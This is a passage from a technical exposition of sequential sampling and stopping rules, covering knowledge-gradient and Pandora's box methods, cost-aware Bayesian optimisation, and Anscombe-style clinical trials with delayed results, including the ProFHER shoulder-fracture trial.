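Under Thompson sampling, the redesign would at first receive about one test in six, because it has about a 16% chance of being best. Sixteen tests of the redesign are worth only 0.0004, so this share is too small to be useful and still uses up part of the budget. Over a long run, Thompson sampling tests the leader almost all the time, because the chance that any other option is best soon becomes tiny. Expected improvement does the same. This suits a doctor treating patients, but someone who must be sure of the final choice needs to keep testing the closest rivals too. A common fix, due to Daniel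 Russo, reserves a fixed share of the tests for the leader's strongest challenger.

Optimal computing budget allocation aims to divide a large number of tests among the options so that the chance of choosing the wrong one at the end is as small as possible. With equal noise, each inferior option is tested in proportion to 1/gap², where the gap is its distance from the best option. The number of tests for the best option is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other options' test counts. The gaps are unknown at first, so the scientist tests every option a few times, estimates the gaps, and updates the shares as results arrive.

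In the long run, the knowledge gradient divides the tests among the options differently. When the number of tests t is large, σ̃ is about σ/t, so the knowledge gradient is roughly exp(−gap²t²/2σ²), leaving out slowly changing factors. The rule always tests the option with the highest value, which keeps the values nearly equal, so t becomes proportional to 1/gap instead of 1/gap². The knowledge gradient therefore gives too many tests to clearly inferior options, compared with the allocation designed for the purpose.

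The next table shows the effect for three options with equal noise and true values of 0, −1 and −2. When each option gets a fixed share of the tests, the chance of a wrong final choice falls exponentially with the number of tests, at a rate that depends on the shares. The last column gives the number of tests each method needs to reach the same very small chance of error, relative to the best possible division of the tests.

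| Method | Best option | Second | Third | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.40 |
| Knowledge gradient | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.17 |
| Optimal computing budget allocation | 45% | 44% | 11% | 1.05 |
| Best possible division | 47% | 46% | 7% | 1 |

These figures apply to large budgets and weight every wrong choice equally. The knowledge gradient is based on the expected payoff of the option chosen, so it weights each mistake by its size. It also uses the prior to choose even the first test, whereas optimal computing budget allocation must first test each option a few times to estimate the gaps. With 30 tests for 20 compounds, that first round leaves hardly any budget. With 10,000 simulation runs for 20 options, it takes up very little of the budget, and the long-run shares matter more.

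## Several unknown options and a price per observation: when to stop

A scientist with a fixed budget of tests stops when they run out. If each test instead has a price and the number of tests is unlimited, the scientist must decide after every result whether to buy another test and, if so, which compound to test. The payoff is the value of the compound chosen at the end, minus the price of all the tests. Chernoff's boundary solves this problem for one unknown option and a known standard. With several unknown options, the optimal plan depends on every estimate and the number of observations behind each, so the full equation is impractical to solve. Most rules in use are therefore approximations, although two special cases have exact answers.

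### Three aims

Chick and colleagues classify methods for choosing among several options by their goal. Many standard methods guarantee a maximum error rate. The scientist names a difference worth detecting, and the method must pick the best option with, say, 90% probability whenever it leads by at least that much. In one of their test problems, five options have a noise standard deviation of 100,000, and the best leads the other four by 10,000. If the noise is known, a single batch needs about 676 observations of each option to reach 90%, or 3,380 in all. At a price of 64 per observation, this costs more than 216,000 to avoid a mistake that would lose 10,000.

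Other methods start with a fixed budget and aim for the best choice within it. Chick and colleagues set this budget at 3,200, which buys 51,200 observations at a price of 1/16 each but only 50 at a price of 64. A first round of ten observations per option uses up all 50.

The remaining aim is to minimize the sum of sampling cost and expected opportunity cost. The scientist then sets neither the error rate nor the budget in advance, because both depend on the price, the noise and the results. The aims overlap, since one could calculate the total cost for many budgets in advance and choose the budget with the lowest. But a fixed budget cannot respond to the data, for example by stopping when one option takes a clear early lead.

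### When no single observation is worth its price

In 2008 Frazier and Powell turned the knowledge gradient into a stopping rule that continues testing as long as some option's knowledge gradient exceeds the price of observing it. Options A, B and C in the previous section had estimates of 10, 9 and 8 and knowledge gradients of 0.004, 0.083 and 0.45. At a price of 0.10 the scientist tests C. If the result leaves C's estimate at 8, its knowledge gradient falls to 0.107 and the scientist tests it again. If the second result also leaves the estimate at 8, no option's knowledge gradient exceeds 0.10, and the scientist stops testing and takes A.

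Like the one-step rule for a single unknown option, this rule stops too early when no single observation is worth its price but a batch is. Chick and Frazier (2009), in *The Conjunction of the Knowledge Gradient and the Economic Approach*, propose two replacements. The simpler one continues if a batch of some size on a single option would be worth its price.

The other also considers batches that cover several options. The exact value of such a batch is awkward to calculate, so Chick and Frazier use an upper bound. Let L be the option with the highest estimate, Δ_i the distance of option i behind it, and s_i² the sum of the predictive variances σ̃² of the two options under the planned batch. The scientist continues if, for some batch,

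Σ s_iΨ(Δ_i/s_i) > price of the batch

where the sum runs over every option except L. Each term is the expected gain from being able to switch from L to option i. The scientist can switch to only one option, so adding the terms counts too much whenever several options overtake L. With 20 unknown options whose estimates all equal the standard, the sum for a very large batch is more than four times the true value. This does little harm early on, when any sensible rule continues. Later, when only one or two rivals are close, the sum is nearly exact. The overcount also offsets an error in the other direction, because the calculation values a batch as if the scientist could not stop partway through it.

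Chick and Frazier tested the rules on a million random problems for each number of options. An observation costs 1, the noise standard deviation is 100,000, the known standard is 0, and the belief about each option has mean 0 and the weight of one observation. The table shows the average sampling cost plus the average opportunity cost.

| Which option to observe | When to stop | Total cost, 2 options | Total cost, 5 options | Total cost, 20 options | Observations, 20 options |
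|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest knowledge gradient | No single observation is worth its price | 2,375 | 5,161 | 8,765 | 46 |
| Highest average value per test in a batch | No batch on one option is worth its price | 413 | 1,027 | 1,764 | 134 |
| Highest average value per test in a batch | No batch on several options passes the test above | 316 | 585 | 1,054 | 181 |
| Largest share of the best batch | No batch on several options passes the test above | 311 | 546 | 1,011 | 449 |
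| Best single batch, equal shares | After the batch | 522 | 1,115 | 3,464 | 2,800 |

(For the single batch, Chick and Frazier print these totals as the opportunity cost alone, but they already include the price of the observations.)

The one-step rule again does worse than a well-chosen single batch. With 20 options it makes 46 observations, little more than two per option. The stopping rule matters much more than the choice of which option to observe. Changing the allocation in the last two sequential rows changes the total cost by at most 7%, while a stopping rule that allows for batches on several options cuts it by 40% when there are 20 options. No exact optimum is available for comparison, so the remaining room for improvement is unknown.

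Chick and Frazier's 2012 paper starts from the exact boundary for one unknown option. A natural extension treats each option in turn as the only unknown, with the best rival's estimate as the standard. If any option's estimate lies inside its band, stopping would be a mistake, because sampling that option alone until its estimate reaches the edge of the band already has a positive expected gain. This rule still stops somewhat too early, because it leaves out what the scientist could learn about the rival. In simulations, the paper's procedures did better than any earlier ones Chick and Frazier knew of.

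### When the options do not compete

A firm that tests 20 independent changes to its website may be able to adopt every change that beats the present version. Each change then adds its gain, minus the price of testing it, to the firm's total payoff. Testing one change affects only that change's contribution, so the firm can maximise each contribution separately. Chernoff's boundary therefore applies to each change, and the order of the tests makes no difference. Jing Xie and Peter Frazier used this decomposition in 2013 to calculate optimal plans for comparing many options with a known standard.

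In the simulated problems above, one unknown option takes 64 observations on average under the optimal boundary and has a total cost of 97. Twenty options that the firm can adopt separately would therefore take about 1,290 observations and cost about 1,940. If the firm can adopt only one of the 20, the best rule in the table takes 449 observations, because the firm has no reason to find out whether an option beats the standard once that option is plainly not the best.

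The decomposition requires the tests to be independent in both their costs and their results. A shared budget or deadline violates this because it makes the options compete for observations. Xie and Frazier also solved a version in which testing may end after any observation with a fixed probability. The probability of continuing acts like a discount factor, and the Gittins index then determines which option to test.

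### Pandora's box

The other exact answer applies when one inspection fully reveals an option's value. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this case in 1979 and described the options as closed boxes, each with its own opening cost.

Suppose a firm can visit two suppliers before signing with one. A visit costs 5 and reveals what the supplier's offer is worth. Supplier A's offer is worth 50 or 70 with equal probability. Supplier B's offer is worth 100 with 20% probability and is otherwise worthless. On average, A's offer is worth 60 and B's only 20.

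Weitzman gives each supplier an index g, the value of an offer in hand that would make the firm indifferent between signing it and paying for the visit. The index is the solution of

E[max(V − g, 0)] = c

where V is the unknown value and c the cost of the visit. For A, 0.5 × (70 − g) = 5 gives g = 60. For B, 0.2 × (100 − g) = 5 gives g = 75. The firm should visit the supplier with the highest index, then continue until the best offer found is at least as high as every remaining index.

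So the firm should visit B first, despite its low average. One time in five, it finds an offer of 100 and stops with a net payoff of 95. Otherwise it visits A and ends up with 60 − 10 = 50 on average. The expected payoff is 59. If the firm visited A first, it would always want to visit B too, because even after an offer of 70, a visit to B costs 5 and brings an expected improvement of 0.2 × 30 = 6. The expected payoff would then be 58, which is lower because the firm would always pay for both visits.

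Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016) explain why the rule is optimal. Suppose an insurer pays for every visit and, in return, takes any amount by which the signed offer's value exceeds its index. By the definition of the index, the insurer breaks even on average if the firm signs every offer that turns out to exceed its index, and loses money if the firm sometimes passes one up. The insured firm receives the value of the signed offer, capped at the index. Without insurance, the firm would receive the sum of both parties' payoffs. Since the insurer can't profit on average, no plan can earn more than the average of the highest capped value. Weitzman's rule reaches this limit because it always signs the offer with the highest capped value and never passes up one that exceeds its index. In the example, A's capped value is 50 or 60 and B's is 75 or 0, and the average of the higher one is 0.2 ×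 75 + 0.8 × 55 = 59.

The order of the visits depends on the price. At a cost of 10 per visit both indices are 50, and at higher costs the firm visits A first. At a cost of 12, the indices are 48 for A and 40 for B, so the firm visits A and signs regardless of what it finds.

With a normal belief, the index is μ + zσ_x, where σ_x is the standard deviation of the belief and z solves Ψ(z) = c/σ_x. If one test revealed a compound's value exactly, the three options in the earlier example would have indices of 11.7, 11.8 and 14.8 at a price of 0.1 per test, and 10.2, 9.9 and 11.4 at a price of 0.5. The higher price moves A ahead of B.

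A box's index exceeds the best value found exactly when the expected improvement over that value exceeds the price. The stopping part of Weitzman's rule therefore looks only one inspection ahead, like the knowledge-gradient rule that did badly above. This stopping rule is exact here because the first inspection of a box reveals everything about it, so the value of a batch has no flat early part that would make the rule stop too soon.

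Weitzman's proof also requires the firm to visit a supplier before signing. Laura Doval showed in 2018 that the rule is no longer optimal in general if the firm may sign without a visit. Noisy tests raise the same difficulty, because the scientist can choose a compound after any number of tests, including none. For each compound, the scientist can either run another test or adopt it immediately, as with the simulated projects that a firm could launch at any time.

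An option inspected in stages still has an exact index if the firm must finish every stage before signing. Suppose the firm can split its visit to B into a telephone call that costs 2 and a site visit that costs 3. The call shows whether B is a serious candidate, which has a 40% chance of being true. A serious candidate's offer is worth 100 half of the time. After a good call, B's index solves 0.5 × (100 − g) = 3, which gives 94. Before the call, B has a 20% chance of a capped value of 94, so its index solves 0.2 × (94 − g) = 2, which gives 84, compared with 75 for the single visit. The expected payoff rises from 59 to 60.8 because, in 60% of cases, the firm avoids the site visit and saves 3.

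*The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation of this kind for any finite number of stages, working backwards from the last. It also covers cases where the searcher can keep some intermediate results, such as a partly trained model that already works. The proof requires bounded values, positive costs and independent options. If one option's result changes the belief about another, no rule that evaluates each option separately is always optimal. The paper shows this with two problems in which each option, considered alone, is the same in both, but the best first inspection differs.

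### Buying evaluations of an unknown function

Bayesian optimisation searches for the highest point of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, such as a machine-learning model's accuracy as a function of its training settings. The searcher has a joint normal belief about the function's values at all points, with strong correlations between neighbouring points. Scully and Terenin point out that if each evaluation has a price and reveals the value at its point, the search is a Pandora's box problem with correlated boxes.

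A popular rule evaluates the point with the highest expected improvement divided by price. If all prices are equal, the price cancels out, so the rule chooses the same points however high or low the price is. In the supplier example, it would visit A first at every price. When prices differ, it can spend too much on cheap points with little potential and neglect an expensive point that might be excellent. Astudillo and colleagues showed in 2021 that the rule can do arbitrarily worse than the optimal plan.

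Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, use Weitzman's index instead. They recalculate every index after each result, following the rule for correlated options in the section on the Gittins index. The rule does not account for what one point would reveal about others, so they expected it to work best in many dimensions, where most points are far apart.

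Xie and colleagues gave every method a fixed budget, so their experiments tested which points the index rule chooses but not when it stops. On random functions of 16 variables drawn from the assumed belief, the index rule clearly beat methods that plan several steps ahead, though the best simple rules did about as well. With 32 variables and equal prices, no method beat choosing points at random. The index rule matched or beat its rivals on a pest-control problem and on landing a simulated spacecraft. It did poorly on a robot-pushing problem and, when prices were equal, on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with few local peaks. Xie and colleagues suspect that functions drawn from the assumed belief have more separate peaks than these two problems, which makes the rule explore too widely. A version that starts with a high price and halves it whenever the rule would stop was more robust.

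*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when to stop. The searcher updates the belief after each result and stops when no unevaluated point has an expected improvement above its price. The price must be in the same units as the objective. For example, someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds of computing to gain one percentage point of accuracy (0.01) has a price of 0.00001 per second.

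Xie and colleagues prove that a search that chooses points by either the index or expected improvement per unit of price does no worse on average than stopping after the first evaluation. This is because every evaluation made before the search stops has an expected improvement at least as large as its price. The guarantee is modest, but many other combinations of selection and stopping rules failed to meet it in their experiments. No stronger guarantee is possible in general, because stopping after the first evaluation is optimal when evaluations are expensive enough.

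They tested the rule on records of 2,000 training configurations for each of 35 data sets. Depending on the price, it ranked among the best three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 26 data sets when the index chose the points, and on 24 to 28 when improvement per unit of price did. Random ranking would put it there on 15, on average. In a second benchmark, on the design of neural networks, two simple rules had lower total costs than this rule on two of the three data sets. One of them stops when the best result has not changed for five evaluations.

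The rule for choosing points and the rule for stopping have to match. With the two selection rules that match it, the stopping rule ended 584 of 600 searches before a limit of 200 evaluations. With Thompson sampling or confidence bounds, searches often reached the limit. Those methods can keep evaluating other points while one with a high expected improvement remains untried, so the stopping condition is never met. Estimated correlations also fluctuate early in a search and can trigger a stop too soon, so Xie and colleagues do not allow any rule to stop during the first 20 evaluations.

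The one-step condition becomes unreliable again when an evaluation reveals only part of the answer. In Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, the searcher trains many models a little at a time and can pause or resume any of them. A further round of training may not pay for itself, yet it may show that this model or another one deserves more. Suppose that a round costs 0.020 and the best expected improvement is 0.015. The one-step rule stops. But if there is a 30% chance that the result raises some model's expected improvement to 0.050, buying one round and then deciding about a second has an expected net gain of

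−0.005 + 0.3 × 0.030 = 0.004

Vu and colleagues make this two-step check whenever the one-step rule would stop, and continue if the gain is certainly positive. They prove that adding the check never lowers the expected payoff if the model of the training curves is right. On recorded training curves from three benchmarks, the check helped on two when the price of training was low. When the price was high, the one-step rule was no worse in most settings. At a high price, fewer further observations are worth buying, so ignoring them reduces the payoff less.

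### A sequential rule without a prior

All of these rules start from a prior belief. For scientists who do not want one, Chick and colleagues propose a sequential rule that estimates everything from the data. Suppose for a moment that the true averages are known. The expected loss from picking the option with the highest sample average is then at most

Σ Δ_iΦ(−Δ_i/√V_i), with V_i = σ_b²/n_b + σ_i²/n_i

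where b is the best option, Δ_i is the gap between it and option i, and n_i is the number of observations of option i. Each term multiplies a gap by the chance that noise reverses it. Differentiating with respect to n_i shows how much one more observation of option i reduces this bound:

M_i = Δ_i²(σ_i²/n_i²)φ(Δ_i/√V_i) / (2V_i^(3/2))

An observation of the best option helps in every comparison, so its M is a sum of such terms, with σ_b²/n_b² in place of σ_i²/n_i². The rule puts estimates in place of the unknown quantities:

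1. Observe every option a few times. Chick and colleagues use ten observations each.
2. Calculate the sample averages and variances, and take the option with the highest average as b.
3. Calculate M for every option and subtract the option's price.
4. If no difference is positive, stop and choose the option with the highest average.
5. Otherwise, make one observation of the option with the largest difference and return to step 2.

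When two options have each been observed ten times, with a noise standard deviation of 100,000 and averages 10,000 apart, M is about 22 for both. The scientist continues if an observation costs 1 and stops if it costs 64.

Chick and colleagues compared this rule with a simpler two-stage rule of their own. The simpler rule estimates the noise from the first ten observations of each option, then makes the remaining observations in one batch, with more for noisier options. It chooses the option with the highest average over both stages. They used five options, prices from 1/16 to 64 and 1,000 simulated runs for each case.

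| True averages | Noise | Sequential rule compared with two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Best option leads, four others tie 10,000 behind | Equal | Costs more when observations are cheap, less at the highest prices |
| Each option 10,000 behind the one before | Lowest for the best option | Performs well |
| Each option 10,000 behind the one before | Highest for the best option | Costs more at every price |

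The sequential rule saves money when the early averages correctly identify poor options, because it stops paying to observe them. When observations are very cheap, it can do worse than a method that guarantees a 90% chance of a correct choice and ignores the price. Chick and colleagues attribute this to the stopping condition looking only one step ahead, and they expect a rule that considers batches to do better.

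The formula for M can also make the rule stop too early when two averages are close, which is when the choice is hardest. M is proportional to the square of the estimated gap, so it approaches zero as the averages get closer. In the two-option example with a price of 1, the rule continues only if the averages differ by between about 2,100 and 190,000. If the true gap is 10,000, there is about a 4% chance that the averages are within about 2,100 of each other after ten observations of each option. The rule then stops, with a chance of choosing the better option that is little above 50%.

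The calculation would be right if the options really were that close, because choosing the wrong one would then lose almost nothing. But after ten observations the estimated gap has a standard error of about 45,000, so a near-tie is weak evidence about the true gap. At a near-tie, someone with a wide normal belief about each option would value one more observation in the thousands, and Chernoff's buyer would never stop there so early. Looking further ahead would not fix this unless the rule also allowed for the likely error in the estimated gap, which a prior and its updated variance describe.

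## A clinical trial whose results arrive late

A clinical trial combines several of the drawbacks of sampling discussed so far. Every patient in it costs money, some patients receive the worse treatment, and the results may take a year to arrive. When the trial ends, everyone who needs treatment gets the one that appeared better. In 1963 the statistician Frank Anscombe described the simplest version of this problem, which leaves out money and delay, in a long review of Peter Armitage's book on sequential medical trials.

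In Anscombe's model, N patients need one of two treatments, and nobody knows either treatment's average result. The doctor first treats n pairs of patients, assigning the two treatments at random within each pair. The difference between the two results in a pair has an unknown mean θ and a known variance σ². The other N − 2n patients then get the treatment that looks better. Compared with a doctor who knew the better treatment from the start, this one loses n|θ| during the trial, plus (N − 2n)|θ| if the treatment chosen afterwards is the worse one. The trial can end in favour of either treatment, so the stopping rule has two boundaries that are mirror images, whereas the doctor in the one-armed bandit could only give up on the new drug.

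### A rule of thumb and the exact answer

Let f be the share of all obtainable information that the doctor already has:

f = (n0 + n)/(n0 + N/2)

Anscombe proposed stopping as soon as the posterior probability that the leading treatment is the worse one falls to f/2. He argued only informally that this should be close to the best rule.

Chernoff and Petkau found the exact boundary in *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data* (1979 report, published as a paper in 1981), using the method of the continuous path and the free edge. A single curve again covers every prior mean, prior variance, noise level and horizon. Early in the trial, the best rule stops when the probability of a mistake is about f, twice Anscombe's level. The argument is the same as for the one-armed bandit, because one more pair also gives one patient a treatment that looks worse by |μ|, and the result helps to choose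 the treatment for nearly N others.

The table shows both rules for 10,000 patients, a very wide prior, and two drugs that each cure about half of the patients who take them. Distances are in posterior standard deviations.

| Patients treated in pairs | Pairs | Distance needed to stop, exact | Distance needed to stop, Anscombe | Lead in cures, exact | Lead in cures, Anscombe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
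| 1% | 50 | 2.33 | 2.58 | 12 | 13 |
| 10% | 500 | 1.44 | 1.64 | 23 | 26 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 25 | 29 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 24 | 24 |
| 90% | 4,500 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 12 | 6 |

Anscombe's rule continues too long in the first half of the horizon and stops too soon in the second half, but it performs nearly as well as the exact rule. Across the cases that Chernoff and Petkau tabulated, the expected loss under the exact rule was between 94% and 100% of the loss under Anscombe's. The statistician David Siegmund had noticed the rule's good performance in 1978. Even halving the permitted error probability moves the boundary only from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations.

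Another simple rule, which stops when no further batch of fixed size would help, performs much worse because it stops far too early. The best single batch is worse still. With a prior mean of zero it contains

n = N/(3 + √(9 + 4N/n0))

pairs, or 49 when N is 10,000 and the prior is worth one pair. The expected loss is then about 79σ, compared with about 3,990σ if the doctor split all the patients evenly and never chose. The loss from the best batch grows with √N, and the loss from the exact sequential rule only with (log N)².

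The curve assumes that the doctor can stop at any instant, not only after whole pairs. To see how much this matters, Chernoff and Petkau solved the original problem exactly for 100 patients, or at most 50 pairs, by working backwards. After the usual correction of 0.583 steps, the curve agreed closely with the exact answer.

### A charge for the treatment that looks worse

Armitage objected that Anscombe's model leaves out a doctor's duty to give the present patient the treatment the doctor believes is best. In a paired trial, one patient in each pair always gets the other treatment. As a compromise, Chernoff and Petkau suggested a penalty proportional to how much worse the treatment currently looks, like the one Chernoff had used for the one-armed bandit. They later included this version among the problems in their work on numerical methods.

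A charge equal to the estimated shortfall again doubles the error probability at which the trial should stop, from f to about 2f. With 10,000 patients, the lead needed to stop the trial after 50 pairs falls from about 12 cures to about 10. In 1987 Petkau solved a version in which the trial must end before it has used a fixed fraction of the patients.

### Other beliefs, and patients outside the trial

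*Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) applies the same method to any prior with a finite mean. All normal priors share one boundary because they differ only in where the path starts. Any other shape of prior needs its own boundary, which a computer finds by solving an integral equation backwards from the end of the horizon. If the prior is asymmetric, so are the boundaries. A prior with two equally likely values, g and −g, also gives the rule with the best worst case for a doctor who knows the size of the gap between the treatments but not which one is better.

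They also let the horizon be random, for instance because a better drug may replace both treatments at any time. In one case they solve, a conventional significance test would be right. The expected number of patients still to come grows in proportion to the evidence collected so far, as it does under a certain heavy-tailed distribution of the horizon. Because that proportion stays constant, the best rule stops at a fixed number of posterior standard deviations. With a known horizon, the significance level has to rise over time from nearly 0 to 50%.

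A third change concerns patients outside the trial, most of whom, if the disease is common, will receive the standard treatment until the trial ends. If the new treatment looks better, they go without it for every further month of recruitment. With q outside patients for each one in the trial, Jobjörnsson and Christensen find that the early error probability at which the new treatment should be chosen is f(1 + 2q)/(1 + q). If a trial of 1,000 patients runs for a year while a million others receive the standard treatment, q is 1,000 and the permitted level rises from f to nearly 2f.

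### Results still in the pipeline

Anscombe's doctor sees each result at once. *A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2017) uses the example of a coronary stent trial that recruited 529 pairs of patients in about seven months and followed each patient for a year. The last patient had been treated before the first one-year result arrived, so no stopping rule could have shortened recruitment.

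The model measures everything in money. Each pair of patients costs c. The result of a pair is the extra health from the new treatment, multiplied by the sum that the health service will pay for a unit of health, minus the extra cost of the treatment. Its mean θ is unknown. After the trial, P patients get the chosen treatment, and switching to the new one may cost a fixed sum I. Results arrive τ pairs late, so the trial has three stages. While the first τ pairs enter, no results are available. Results then arrive as recruitment continues, and the investigators can stop recruiting at any time, but they cannot restart. After stopping, they wait for the results of the τ pairs already treated but not yet observed, and then choose a treatment.

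When results arrive late, someone who stops recruiting still receives τ results that are already paid for. With no switching cost, these results add Pσ̃Ψ(|μ|/σ̃) to the payoff, where σ̃ is the predictive standard deviation for a batch of τ pairs. A new pair is worth only what it adds to that amount. In an invented example, Chick and colleagues set c at 500, σ at 20,000, the prior standard deviation at 2,000 (so n0 is 100), P at 20,000 and τ at 1,000 pairs, a year's recruitment. Without delay, the first pair at an estimate of zero would be worth about 1.6 million. With results from 1,000 pairs still to come, the next pair adds about 690, not much more than its cost of 500. The main reason to keep recruiting is then to keep the trial open while more results come in. Recruitment should therefore continue over a narrower range of estimates than without delay.

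The final choice can also differ from the one suggested by the boundary that ended recruitment. For example, a trial may stop recruiting because the new treatment is ahead, then reject it after the remaining results arrive from patients already enrolled.

A sequential trial is sometimes the wrong design because of the delay. The investigators must pay 500,000 for 1,000 pairs before any result can influence recruitment, and when the prior mean is far from zero, the information is worth less than that. The next table is calculated from the formula for the value of a batch.

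| Prior mean | Best design | Pairs | Gain over deciding at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sequential | At least 1,000 | More than 14 million |
| 3,500 | Fixed sample | About 430 | About 141,000 |
| 3,800 | Fixed sample | About 310 | About 22,000 |
| 4,000 | No trial | 0 | 0 |

At a prior mean of 3,500, even perfect information would be worth only about 650,000. A batch of 430 pairs costs 215,000 and captures more than half of that value, but recruitment ends before the first result arrives, so the trial cannot be sequential. If the prior mean is above about 3,900, no batch is worth its cost, and the health service should adopt the new treatment without a trial. If it is below −3,900, the health service should keep the standard treatment. When Chick and colleagues halved the delay to 500 pairs, no prior mean called for a fixed sample.

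### A trial of shoulder fractures

Between 2008 and 2011, the ProFHER trial assigned 250 British patients with a displaced fracture of the upper arm bone, near the shoulder, to surgery or a sling. It found no difference in how well their shoulders recovered. Surgery cost £1,758 more per patient and gave 0.01 fewer quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by their quality). The trial had a fixed sample size and cost about £1.47 million. In *Cost-effective clinical trial design*, Forster, Brealey and colleagues (2021) asked when the model with delay would have stopped the trial.

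They estimated the cost per pair, c, from the trial's accounts. Recruitment and follow-up cost about £1.02 million, and they assumed that half of this varied with the number of patients. Dividing that half by 125 pairs gives a c of £4,080. The trial recruited about 47 pairs a year and measured the outcome after one year, so the delay τ is 47 pairs. They gave the prior a mean of zero and the weight of only two pairs, valued a quality-adjusted life year at £20,000, and assumed that the investigators would look at the data after every ten pairs.

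On the real data, surgery looked worth its cost at first, but its estimated net benefit later turned negative. The estimate crossed the lower boundary, at −£1,110 per patient, when 107 pairs had entered the trial and 60 had been followed for a year. Results from the other 47 pairs would have moved it to about −£1,810, so the recommendation would have been the sling, as in the real trial. The rule would have enrolled 18 fewer pairs, or 36 fewer patients, and saved about £73,000, or 5% of the budget.

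That outcome comes from a single sequence of results. To see how much it depended on luck, Forster and colleagues drew 5,000 new sequences at random from the trial's data.

| Design | Average pairs | Sequences that end with the sling |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, at most 125 pairs | 73 | 91% |
| Fixed, 125 pairs | 125 | 96% |
| Sequential, at most 250 pairs | 77 | 92% |
| Fixed, 250 pairs | 250 | 99% |

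Compared with the real trial, the sequential trial saves £196,000 on average if it can grow to 250 pairs and £210,000 if it can't. It also picks surgery about twice as often as the fixed trial of 125 pairs. The spread of the simulated estimates implies a noise standard deviation of about £11,000 per pair, six times the gap, so some mistakes are unavoidable at these sample sizes. In about 10% of the sequences, recruitment ended because surgery was ahead, and the results still in the pipeline then reversed the verdict. Without those late results, the rule would have made far more mistakes.

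When Forster and colleagues drew results from a normal distribution instead, the average rose from 77 to 88 pairs. The maximum size hardly affected the boundary over the first 125 pairs. The price is less certain because the even split between fixed and variable costs is a guess.

### When nobody knows the noise

These calculations take σ as known. In practice the investigators learn about it from the same data as θ. The standard method adds a second belief, in which the precision 1/σ² has a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities. Two numbers, ξ and χ, describe that belief, and the expected variance is χ/(ξ − 1). Each reading x raises ξ by ½ and χ by

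t(μ − x)²/[2(t + 1)]

where t counts the observations behind the current estimate μ, including the prior's. A reading far from μ therefore raises the expected noise.

This fixes a weakness in the workshop's calculation, in which a reading of 500 left the engineers as confident as a reading of 5. If they start with ξ = 3 and χ = 8, the expected variance is again 4. A reading of 5 raises it to 4.8, while a reading of 500 raises it to about 24,900. After the reading of 500, their estimate of the gain is still 250.5, but the standard deviation of their belief about it is 112 instead of 1.4.

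The belief about θ then follows a Student t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. The formula for the value of a batch is similar, with the t-distribution replacing the normal. For a fixed sample, this is the only change. A sequential trial is harder because the boundary depends on the estimated noise, the estimate of θ, and the number of results.

*Optimal Sequential Sampling with Delayed Observations and Unknown Variance* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2015) compares three shortcuts. The first and quickest uses the current estimate of the variance in the boundary for known noise, ignoring the uncertainty about that estimate. The second solves the boundary equation with the variance of the random moves in the estimated mean multiplied by ν/(ν − 2), where ν = 2ξ. The third continues sampling whenever some batch would be worth its cost under the t-distribution. In the paper's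 version of the stents example, where ν starts at 80, the factor is only 1.026, and the second method gives a somewhat smaller region for continuing than the first. The third gives a smaller region still, but doesn't require solving an equation. These results were preliminary and did not include the money lost by using each shortcut. Chernoff and Petkau conjectured that their own table would remain nearly optimal for large trials with unknown noise.

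### Objections and replies

Regulators usually limit the chance of approving a treatment that is no better than the old one, often to 2.5%. The cost-based rule does not limit this chance. If two treatments are equally good, the prior is neutral and switching is free, the rule leads to adopting the new one half of the time. A defender of the rule can reply that choosing either of two equal treatments loses nothing, and that a real switching cost makes the rule stricter, because the new treatment must then be better by I/P per patient. This will not satisfy a regulator who distrusts the sponsor's figures or fears harms that the model leaves out.

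Jobjörnsson and Christensen use this objection to argue that the conventional rule can be too strict. Suppose that a regulator requires significance at 2.5% in two independent trials, which is a combined probability of 0.000625. For a rare disease with 100,000 patients and a trial of 100, it is optimal in Anscombe's model to stop the trial and use the new treatment at a p-value of about 0.001. A regulator who rejects a treatment with a p-value between these two figures harms patients, because even someone free to continue the trial would stop and adopt the treatment. For a common disease with 100 million patients and a trial of 1,000, the model's threshold is 0.00001, so the conventional rule is more lenient. The argument doesn't settle what to do in that case, because the optimal choice in the model is to collect more data, whereas the regulator has to decide now.

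The prior matters most when it favors not running a trial. In the invented example, if the prior mean is 4,000 and the standard deviation is 2,000, the best choice is to run no trial. If the standard deviation were 3,000, a fixed trial of 1,000 pairs would be worth about 1.8 million more than it costs. An overconfident panel could therefore cancel a valuable study. Pilot studies and structured interviews with experts can help, and Forster and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their prior almost no weight. P is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how many years the decision will last. But the natural unit of the boundary, with c/P in place of c, varies only with the cube root of P, so an eightfold error in P changes the unit by a factor of two.

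A trial also produces information that the boundary does not account for, such as side effects and differences between kinds of patient, and a shorter trial produces less of it. Forster and colleagues consider the model unsuitable for trials that are mainly about safety. It also does not fit outcomes such as survival time, where the delay varies from patient to patient. Early stopping tends to exaggerate the estimated effect, and the method does not yet include the usual corrections.

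Doctors must also believe the result. In 37% of the simulated ProFHER trials, recruitment stopped at the first look, after ten pairs had been followed up and 57 recruited. About half of the surgeons who answered a survey said that ProFHER had changed their practice, and Forster and colleagues doubt that a trial less than half as large would have done so. If a small trial persuades fewer doctors, fewer patients benefit from it, and the model overstates its value because it holds P fixed.

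The ethical objection that Armitage discussed is still unresolved. The model also puts a price on a unit of health, as those who run publicly funded health services already do when they decide which treatments to buy. Chick and colleagues can include the trial patients' own benefits in the total they maximise. Little research has examined whether patients would join a trial that might be stopped because of cost.

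### Where these designs stand

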